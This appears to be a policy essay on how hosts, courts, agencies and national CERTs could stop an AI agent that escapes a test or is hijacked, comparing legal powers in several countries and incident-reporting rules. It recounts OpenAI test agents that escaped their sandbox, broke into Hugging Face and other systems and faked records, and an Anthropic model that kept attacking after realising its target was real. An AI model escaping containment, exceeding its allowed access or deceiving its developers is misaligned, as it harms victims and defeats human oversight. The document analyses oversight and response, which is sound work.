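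Faster suspensions will hit more innocent customers, and a mistake can do a lot of damage even if the host corrects it quickly. On 19 May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google restored access to the account within 19 minutes of Railway's monitoring first detecting failures. The outage still lasted about eight hours, because disks, machines and networks had to recover separately.

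The outage also made Railway's customers on AWS and on Railway's own machines unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to them ran on Google Cloud. InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, and that Google gave no public explanation for the suspension.

Railway at least had an account manager to call. CIO Influence describes how Google Cloud repeatedly suspended SSLMate, a much smaller company. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, appealed one suspension and two days later received an automated message saying that access was now completely suspended. Google restored the service after he posted about it on social media.

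Hosts should still respond to attacks in these cases, but with narrower measures. Blocking one machine's outgoing traffic for an hour does far less harm than suspending an account, and it is easy to reverse. It also suits cases where an agent has been hijacked, because the agent's operator may run essential services from the same account. A host should reserve account suspension for customers who appear to be the attacker, and have a person available at any hour to hear appeals.

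### A host's largest customers

A host may also be too slow to act, especially against a customer that brings in a large share of its revenue. AI developers are among cloud providers' biggest customers. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS over seven years. Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and have invested billions in it.

Railway's case offers limited reassurance that cloud providers will suspend large customers. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* calls Railway a major customer of Google Cloud, and the automated system suspended it anyway. But Railway is far smaller than OpenAI, and no manager had to decide whether to lose its business.

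Suspending a company like OpenAI would also be the wrong response to a runaway test, since it could cut off millions of people who use its products. Part of OpenAI's research infrastructure ran in a public cloud in July. Its provider needed a way to isolate that part and someone at OpenAI to call. The two companies could agree in advance which networks the provider may isolate, on what evidence, and who must answer the phone. The provider's engineers could also cite the agreement if their sales colleagues objected.

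### Agents on privately owned machines

Attackers can run capable open-weight models on their own computers, without a cloud provider. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's July disclosure said that four small desktop AI computers can run GLM-5.2, the model the company used for its investigation. These machines would be slower than a rented cluster, but one agent, given enough time, may be enough to break into a poorly defended company.

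The attacker still needs an internet connection, which its provider can cut off. That provider is hard to find because attackers usually send traffic through rented or hijacked machines elsewhere. The companies hosting those machines can stop the relays but not the agent, as was the case for Modal.

### Verifying customers

One proposal is to make cloud providers check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American providers and their foreign resellers. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the rule would mainly have required a programme to identify foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* adds that providers would also have had to monitor and report certain activity.

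The rule appears to have stalled. It rested on two executive orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* (VOVE ID, 2026) still describes the final version as forthcoming and says providers would then have a year to comply. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in presenting such rules as inevitable.

Customer checks have advanced further through export controls on AI chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the US government imposes them case by case when it approves exports, including some to China. These conditions are meant to control access to advanced chips and don't create a general duty to verify everyone who rents a machine.

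Verification would help most in a case like the hospital's. The group would need a convincing false identity for each provider, and reusing one could help investigators link its accounts. But the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so an American shell company could have avoided it.

Identity checks at sign-up would have done little in July, because they establish who opened an account, not who is using it now, and the agents used accounts and applications that belonged to real people. Criminals do the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who run AI models on other people's cloud accounts, leaving the owners with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

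In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers do more than check identities and act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would keep records of large-scale computing, verify that customers follow AI rules and, in some cases, help to enforce them. The proposal is attractive because a few companies own most of the machines suitable for training the largest models, and they can measure computing use without reading a customer's data.

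That approach works better for training than for attacks. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, whereas the agent in the hospital example needs one rented machine for a night. A reporting threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary businesses. For this kind of incident, a provider would do more good by answering emergency reports at any hour and passing on the addresses of other hosts.

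## Who has legal authority to shut an agent down

The developer and the host can stop an agent because they control the model or the machines. If they refuse, delay or can't be reached, the victim organisation needs someone with the legal power to make them act, or to act in their place. People often confuse three forms of authority:

- The right to defend: an organisation stops an agent on its own systems.
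- The power to order: a court or agency tells another organisation to stop the agent, and can punish it for refusing.
- The power to enter: someone goes into another organisation's machines without its permission and stops the agent there.

### What a victim may do on its own systems

A victim organisation does not need permission to close connections, end programs or cancel credentials on systems it runs. Hugging Face did this in July without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

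Agents read the files they find, so one unusual option is for a victim to put a notice on its own server saying that the system is real and the agent should stop. This wouldn't always work. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it realised its target was real, but another carried on. Such a notice is probably lawful, but planting instructions that made the agent delete files on its operator's machines would be much riskier, because US law forbids knowingly sending commands that intentionally damage someone else's computer.

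### Why a victim may not enter the attacker's machines

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but it has no exception for victims of an attack. A company that "hacks back" can therefore face prosecution and a lawsuit.

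Supporters of loosening the ban argue that companies have the skill to respond to attacks and can do so faster than the police. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States over $20 billion a year. It notes that large technology companies own much of the infrastructure involved, and that some have intelligence capabilities close to a government's. Attacks by agents strengthen the case for loosening the ban, since an agent can do a great deal of damage before police open an investigation.

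The main objection to striking back is that the machine sending the attack may belong to another victim. Schneier (2026), in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, adds that a legal system aims at justice, while a vigilante aims at expediency. In the July incident, if Hugging Face had struck back at the machines it could see, it would have hit a Modal customer's application and a stranger's storage account, though neither owner had attacked anyone.

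In August 2026 President Trump created a narrow way around the ban. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme that lets vetted American companies enter and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies act under federal control, and an official at the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing. A company that finds it has hit an American's system or a machine in the United States must stop and report it.

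The programme would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI is neither foreign nor a criminal group. It might help against a foreign gang running an open-weight model on rented machines abroad. But approval takes time, and CSIS warns that telling criminals apart from state hackers can take months. The memorandum partly addresses this difficulty by presuming that a group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

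Companies that join also take a legal risk. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), it is unclear how far the exemption for government agencies protects a private company working for one. An American contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws. Cooley also points out that an approved operation could run through a host's systems without the host's knowledge.

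### What US courts can order

A victim that can't enter the attacker's machines can ask a court to order the operator to stop. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for an injunction, subject to conditions such as a minimum loss, usually $5,000.

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the agent's operator. The victim must show by sworn evidence that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, and must explain any attempt to notify the operator. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. It binds the operator, its staff and anyone knowingly acting with them. A cloud provider with no part in the attack may not be bound, though courts can sometimes order third parties to help under the All Writs Act.

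The main legal difficulty is intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no court has decided how to measure it when an AI system causes the intrusion. As a way round this, they propose using a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could count as reckless.

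This theory has a gap because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction over the Morris worm, but Robert Morris wrote that program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox. A victim could also plead negligence, which requires no intent, but a judge deciding within hours might hesitate to accept an untested claim.

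The FBI can ask for a warrant instead. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure used to confine most warrants to a judge's own district. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of computers in many districts in either of two situations:

1. Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or the data is.
2. The investigation concerns illegal damage to computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more of the 94 federal districts.

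Rule 41 lets the government, but not private companies, obtain warrants to enter computers remotely. The rule covers searching, seizing and copying data and doesn't mention ending a running program, but investigators have used such warrants to remove malicious software from infected machines. Its provision for damaged computers in five or more districts suits an agent that has spread widely. That provision would not cover three rented machines attacking one hospital, because the rented machines aren't damaged, so the FBI would need ordinary warrants or the hosting companies' co-operation.

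A warrant also requires probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime. If nobody told the agent to attack, doubt about whether anyone had criminal intent could therefore slow the police as well as the victim.

### What US agencies can order

No federal agency has a general power to order a private company to switch off an AI agent. CISA has the most relevant expertise, but its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. In an emergency, it can order those agencies to take any lawful action on their systems, including systems that contractors run for them. It can't give the same order to OpenAI, Hugging Face or a private hospital.

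The Commerce Department has shown that it can get a model withdrawn within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on 12 June 2026. The letter barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

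Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

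Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such use, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so the customer has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether.

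Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended them on 30 June, 18 days after the letter (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

Export controls are a poor tool for stopping a particular agent because they restrict who may receive a technology. If a developer's American staff run a test on the developer's own machines in the United States, they are probably not exporting anything.

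### The European Union and Germany

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

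The procedure is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than with an attack in progress. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten this period in urgent cases. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

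NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, gives national authorities the more direct power to issue binding instructions to "essential entities", including large cloud providers, on the measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident. Normally the company sees the preliminary findings and can comment first, but the authority may skip this step if it would impede an immediate response. The directive does not list AI developers as such, and a cloud provider whose customer's agent attacks somebody else could argue that its own services are working normally, so it has no incident to remedy.

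Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can also order telecoms providers with more than 100,000 customers to block or redirect traffic when there is a specific and substantial danger to protected systems, such as those of the federal government or critical infrastructure. It can also order the provider to send infected machines commands that remove a named malicious program, if the provider is technically able to do so and the cost is reasonable. The BSI must first get the telecoms regulator's agreement and, for clean-up commands, the data protection commissioner's as well. A provider can challenge the order in court but must obey it in the meantime.

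Blocking traffic cuts an agent off from its target or its model without anyone having to find the operator, but it doesn't end the agent's program.

### Australia and Japan

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the home affairs minister authorise emergency measures when a cyber incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security through its effect on critical infrastructure. The minister must find that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The government can then order a company to take or refrain from a specific action. If the company is unwilling or unable to act, the Australian Signals Directorate can work on the company's systems itself, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

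This power to enter is meant for the systems under attack and others in critical sectors, which include data storage and processing. The minister can't use it to authorise an offensive operation against the attacker.

Japan has gone further with laws passed in May 2025, which allow specially designated police officers to act against a computer involved in an attack if leaving it alone could cause serious harm. They may order its administrator to take protective measures, or access it remotely and disable the attack themselves. An independent commission must approve the action beforehand or, if there is no time, be told promptly afterwards. If the computer is abroad, the police must first consult the foreign minister. The armed forces can take similar action against highly organised attacks from abroad. These powers were due to take effect by late November 2026, too late for the July incident.

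The Japanese law is unusually well suited to attacks by agents because it focuses on the computer and the harm. The police don't have to establish who the operator is or whether anyone meant the agent to attack.

The table compares the main powers. Where the law sets no time, the speeds are estimates.

| Who | May order or do what | To whom | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court, by injunction | Order a party to stop | The operator and those acting with it | Hours to days | A hearing, usually within 14 days, then appeal |
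| FBI, with a Rule 41 warrant | Search remotely, seize and copy data | Computers whose location is concealed, or damaged ones in five or more districts | Hours to days, once there is evidence of a crime | A judge approves beforehand |
| CISA | Order any lawful protective action | Federal civilian agencies only | Hours | No judge needed |
| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence | Companies exporting controlled technology | At once | Very limited |
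| European Commission | Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Developers of general-purpose models | Normally at least ten working days | EU courts |
| National authorities under NIS2 | Give binding instructions | Essential entities, including large cloud providers | At once if urgent | National courts |
| Germany's BSI | Order blocking, redirection or clean-up commands | Large telecoms providers | Hours, after other agencies agree | Courts, but the order stands meanwhile |
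| Australian government | Give directions, or step in as a last resort | Companies in critical sectors | Hours to days | Limited review by the courts |
| Japanese police | Order protective measures, or disable the attack | Computers involved in a serious attack | At once in an emergency | An independent commission |

### Who could have stopped OpenAI's agents on 12 July

Suppose Hugging Face had learned at noon UTC on Sunday 12 July that the agents were OpenAI's. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's production servers for about 20 hours, and it was five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

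Hugging Face's lawyers could have asked a federal judge in California for a restraining order. Courts have judges on call at weekends, but the lawyers would have needed sworn evidence, a complaint and an argument about intent. They might have had an order by Sunday night, though Monday seems more likely, and by then Hugging Face was already cutting the agents off. The judge would also have wanted to know whether anyone had called OpenAI. A call that reached someone who could stop the tests would probably have ended the attack without an order.

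The FBI could have sought an ordinary warrant for OpenAI's machines, perhaps by telephone. It would then have had to find the right machines among OpenAI's own and those in a public cloud. The five-district provision would probably not have applied, since Hugging Face was the only known victim with damaged systems.

CISA could have called OpenAI but could not have given it orders. The company might have stopped out of fear if Commerce had sent it a letter, as Anthropic had after receiving a similar one a month earlier, but the legal basis for the letter would have been even weaker. The European Commission could not yet use its Article 93 powers, which took effect on 2 August. OpenAI's cloud provider could have isolated the research machines under its contract, but no one could easily have forced the provider to do so.

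So it is unlikely that anyone could have compelled OpenAI to stop that day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to suspend or shut down a system. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

But the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, though it does not define "other structured testing". The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain why it fits this case poorly.

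Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, whereas OpenAI's failure was an ordinary one of bad containment and no outside oversight. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits and clear liability. Her account of the causes is fair, but these measures don't help a victim during an attack if the operator doesn't respond, so there is still a case for having a kill switch alongside them.

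### Mistaken and abusive orders

The June letter also shows the risk of letting one official have a model withdrawn. Rozenshtein describes a dispute over the basic facts. The government's side said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained something close to a cyber weapon. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company, which made a political motive easy to suspect.

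The decision faced few checks. A senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also reached far beyond its stated target, because American users lost access too. Such an order can take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it.

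Honest mistakes are at least as likely. In July the visible evidence pointed to bystanders, and an attacker could plant such evidence to have a competitor's agents shut down. Attackers could also target the power to order shutdowns. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. Developers can already cut off their own models, so the added danger depends on whether a new switch can be operated from outside the company.

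The AI Kill Switch Act has more safeguards than the June letter did. An order must be proportionate. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing it, and report to Congress afterwards. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary has five days to answer, and an appeals court can review the order. But the order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, and if the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused.

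The bill's trigger is also very broad. It covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include a trivial malfunction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) considers it still unclear who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified.

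The rules for restraining orders are a better template. An official with written evidence could order a company to stop a named agent or test for, say, 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it. Stopping one test for three days does little harm if the official is wrong. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use should require a judge's prior approval, except where lives are at risk.

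### When operator, host and victim are in three countries

The July case was legally simple in one respect, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. Suppose instead that a company in Australia operates an agent on a rented machine in Germany, and the agent attacks a car factory in Japan.

The Japanese police have the strongest power, but the machine is in Germany. They can order the German host to act, but they can't enforce the order there. They could enter the machine remotely after consulting the foreign minister, but doing so without Germany's consent might break German law and provoke a diplomatic dispute.

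Germany can reach the machine but has less reason to act. The BSI's power over telecoms providers protects German systems, and a factory in Japan is unlikely to qualify. German police could seize the machine in a criminal investigation, probably after a formal request from Japan. Australia's emergency power doesn't apply, because no Australian infrastructure is in danger. These emergency powers generally protect a country's own systems, so the country that can reach the agent may be unable to use them for a victim elsewhere.

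All three countries belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to have a contact point available day and night. The contact points can get evidence preserved quickly and start a request for legal help. They are not a channel for ordering a shutdown, and formal requests often take months.

The factory's best chance that day would be the German host's terms of service, which apply wherever the victim is. The host can suspend the machine without waiting for any of the three governments. If it won't, the factory can hire a German lawyer to seek an injunction from a local court.

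## National CERTs and other government bodies as co-ordinators

A victim organisation needs to know which companies are involved before it can complain to the right host or ask a court for the right order. A national CERT may be able to identify them. CERTs receive reports from many organisations, so their staff may notice when two organisations, unaware of each other, report the same intruder. There is no sign that a CERT connected reports in this way in July 2026, although doing so would have been ordinary CERT work.

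### What a national CERT does with a report

Procedures vary by country, but the work usually includes these steps:

1. Triage. Staff check that the report is genuine and rank it by the harm the intruder could still do. An active intruder in a hospital's network comes before one that a software company has already shut out.
2. Advice. The CERT helps the victim contain the intrusion, usually by phone, and may send specialists in the most serious cases.
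3. Comparison. Analysts search earlier reports for the same addresses, file names and methods.
4. Contact. The CERT finds out who holds the addresses or accounts in the report and writes to them. Companies tend to answer a government agency sooner than a stranger, and the CERT can leave out the victim's name.
5. Warning. The CERT tells other likely targets what to look for, or publishes an alert. A colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol shows how far recipients may pass a warning on, from red (only the people addressed) to clear (anyone).
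6. Foreign help. If the attacking machine is abroad, the CERT asks its counterpart there to contact the host. Many of these teams know each other through FIRST, an international association founded in 1990.

CISA, the US agency that does this work, has shown that it can warn victims in time. When security researchers tell it that criminals have entered a network but not yet locked its files for ransom, CISA alerts the network's owner. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023.

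CISA also has close ties with its foreign counterparts. In May, CISA (2026), the NSA and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. Tracing an agent overnight would require them to work together much faster than writing guidance does, but the staff involved at least know whom to contact at the other agencies.

### How a CERT could have joined the two halves in July

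If OpenAI and Hugging Face had each reported to CISA within three days, CISA could have connected the two incidents up to four days before the companies did. OpenAI found on 5 July that somebody had created an administrator account on its package server, so CISA would have had the server's hostname by 8 July. Hugging Face cut off its intruder on 13 July, so its report would have arrived by 16 July. If that report contained the same hostname, a simple search would have matched the two.

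That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have led OpenAI to stop its agents before they broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. It would also have worked even if neither company had suspected the other, which is the main advantage of a central collector over direct contact.

The example assumes that Hugging Face had found the hostname by then, and that OpenAI would have regarded damage by its own agents as something to report. The second assumption is more doubtful, because on 5 July OpenAI thought it had an internal problem and had fixed it.

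A CERT could not have helped during Anthropic's three incidents, because neither Anthropic nor the victims it managed to contact had noticed them. It could have helped afterwards, perhaps by reaching the one victim that Anthropic says has not replied. It might also have helped to trace the owners of the fifteen systems that ran the package Claude had published.

CISA changed its reporting form on 9 November, partly because it expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The form now describes an intruder's actions using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It also has a question on whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these four clearly fits an operator's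 own escaped agent, though "insider threat" might be the closest. CISA could easily add a question about whether an AI agent was involved, and whose it was.

### What CERTs lack

A CERT sees only what other organisations send it. It has no access to a developer's transcripts, so it can match a hostname but can't find out what instructions the agent had or whether the agent is still running.

Its analysts are also more used to malware and network traffic than to language models. Few have had to judge whether a model's written reasoning is honest, or whether an agent that claims to have stolen data really did. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has more of this knowledge. But CAISSI is in the Commerce Department, while CISA is in Homeland Security, and evaluating models is very different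 from responding to emergencies.

CERTs usually can't compel a private company to answer questions, let alone to shut an agent down. Congress gave CISA a limited subpoena power, which took effect in 2021, to make internet providers identify the customer behind a critical infrastructure system with a known security flaw. CISA could use it to find out which water company has left a control panel exposed, but the power is meant for finding the owners of vulnerable machines rather than attacking ones.

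One benefit of weak powers is that a company may speak more freely to an agency that can't punish it. US law also lets CISA protect some voluntary reports from disclosure. OpenAI's lawyers would still have to consider that a frank report might reach a state attorney general by another route.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the most direct guidance so far on what an agent's operator should do, including when other organisations are affected. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes the guidance as aimed especially at models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards, which closely matches OpenAI's July tests.

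| Stage | Practice | How it relates to OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Agents reached the internet through the package server |
| Prepare | 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Word of the message board did not reach the responsible leaders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face |
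| Detect | 4. Check and secure the monitors | Agents read credentials for a monitoring tool on 19 July |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | OpenAI preserved the server's storage on 5 July |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down unwanted activity | Staff let the run of 27 June continue |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July and agents got out the next day |
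| Report | 8. Co-ordinate with affected parties | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Report | 9. Notify government | OpenAI mentions no report |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

The first and most technical practice is to give agents only the access their task needs, restrict them to an approved list of network connections, and run them on machines that the operator discards after one task. Operators should also limit the channels through which agents can talk to each other, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Each of these measures would have made the July attack harder. Discarding the machines would have helped least unless OpenAI had also discarded the shared package server.

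Johnson points out that the agencies warn operators not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. That advice conflicts with the common practice that METR's president described to Congress.

Under the second practice, operators should define severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, which would help them decide when a problem is serious enough to tell others about. They should also set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents and send information. The payroll company in the earlier example would then have had an address to write to at each developer, though it would still have had to guess which developers to contact.

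Only practices 8 and 9 could bring a victim and a CERT into the response. They also address the weakest part of OpenAI's August plans, which was notifying anyone outside the company. But the practices are voluntary, so an operator can follow the first seven without telling anyone outside.

The order of the stages could also mislead a hurried reader, because reporting comes last, after the operator has recovered and is ready to run its agents again. The agencies write that operators should apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, so they don't intend the list as a timetable. But a victim needs to hear from the operator while the agent is still inside its systems, or at least before anyone misuses what the agent took, so practices 8 and 9 would be better placed under Respond.

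The NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the ten practices. This is sensible for large companies that run agents unattended, but a small firm with one rented agent could hardly follow them all.

### The complaint that victims get no help

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the incident response company Mitiga, criticised the guidance on 3 December. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) asks what the guidance offers the victims, who are "dangerously exposed" according to the article's summary. Mitiga sells help to companies that have suffered break-ins, so Parnes has a commercial interest in the question.

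The criticism is still largely correct, because all ten practices describe what an operator should do. Hugging Face could have read the whole list on 13 July without learning whom to call, what to ask for or how soon to expect an answer.

The guidance's title arguably limits it to the training and evaluation of agents. Victims already have SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guidance on incident response, but it is of little use against an unknown operator. NIST plans to update SP 800-61r3 and to work on sharing incident information, following a workshop with more than 400 participants.

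CISA could help victims before a full revision is ready by publishing a short supplement with an emergency contact for each large AI developer and a template for the first evidence package. It could also offer to forward a victim's search terms to all of those developers at once, so the victim wouldn't have to guess which one to contact and its name would stay out of the first message.

### Which laws would have required a report

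A CERT can compare only the reports it receives. According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies in the United States must currently report incidents to CISA. Several laws require or will require reports from AI developers or from victims, but the reports go to different places. The EU's code of practice adds detail for developers that have signed it.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Did it apply in July 2026? |
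|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Possibly, to OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
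| CIRCIA (federal) | Many critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | No, the rule is not final |
| NIS2 (EU) | Essential and important entities | The national CSIRT or another authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice | Possibly, to Hugging Face |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, to OpenAI |

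SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, none of which happened in July. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

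OpenAI's agents faked records during a test of hacking rather than deception, so California could argue that OpenAI had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it discovered its role. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one software company does not show a risk on the scale the law requires. That threshold is too high for an ordinary cross-organisation incident. Still, the office that receives the reports houses the state's cybersecurity centre and may forward reports to the federal government.

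The RAISE Act has a similar definition, so its shorter deadline would not remove this doubt.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. Congress passed it in March 2022, but the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still at the White House on 10 November.

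The proposed rule would cover 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate cited in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). These include organisations in 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, as well as hospitals and some other types of organisation whatever their size. Hugging Face would probably be covered if it belongs to the information technology sector and exceeds the size limit. It would then have had to report by about 16 July. OpenAI might have had to report the compromise of its package server by about 8 July. Those are the two reports in the example above, so CIRCIA comes closest to producing the match between them.

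CIRCIA would also let CISA subpoena covered organisations that fail to report, and the government could enforce the subpoenas in court. Under the proposal, organisations would have to keep their evidence for two years, which would make late discoveries like Anthropic's easier to investigate. Poireault adds that nobody could use a submitted report as evidence in an enforcement action unless the company waived this protection. The protection does not cover the incident itself or a company's answers under subpoena. Many companies want CISA to narrow the final rule, so Hugging Face or OpenAI could still fall outside it.

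The EU's NIS2 directive already has the fastest reporting schedule. The CSIRT must respond to a company's early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks for it. If an incident affects several member states, their authorities must tell one another. Hugging Face has an office in Paris and might count as a cloud provider, but its duties would depend on its legal establishment in the EU and on how far France had put the directive into national law.

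Of the rules for developers, the EU code of practice best fits the July incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta declined, but the AI Act itself still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover its unreleased research model, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

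The reporting deadlines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code start when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI learned of the July incident on 20 July, the day the two companies made the match, so even a one-hour deadline would not have produced an earlier report. A duty to report internal break-ins might have helped more, because it would have applied from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised administrator account. A report at that point would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, which had not yet begun, but it could have given an agency a hostname to compare with Hugging Face's evidence.

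### CISA's position in late 2026

CISA has experience of attacks by agents. On 30 November it issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. People ordered these attacks, so they belong to kinds (b) and (d) rather than to runaway tests.

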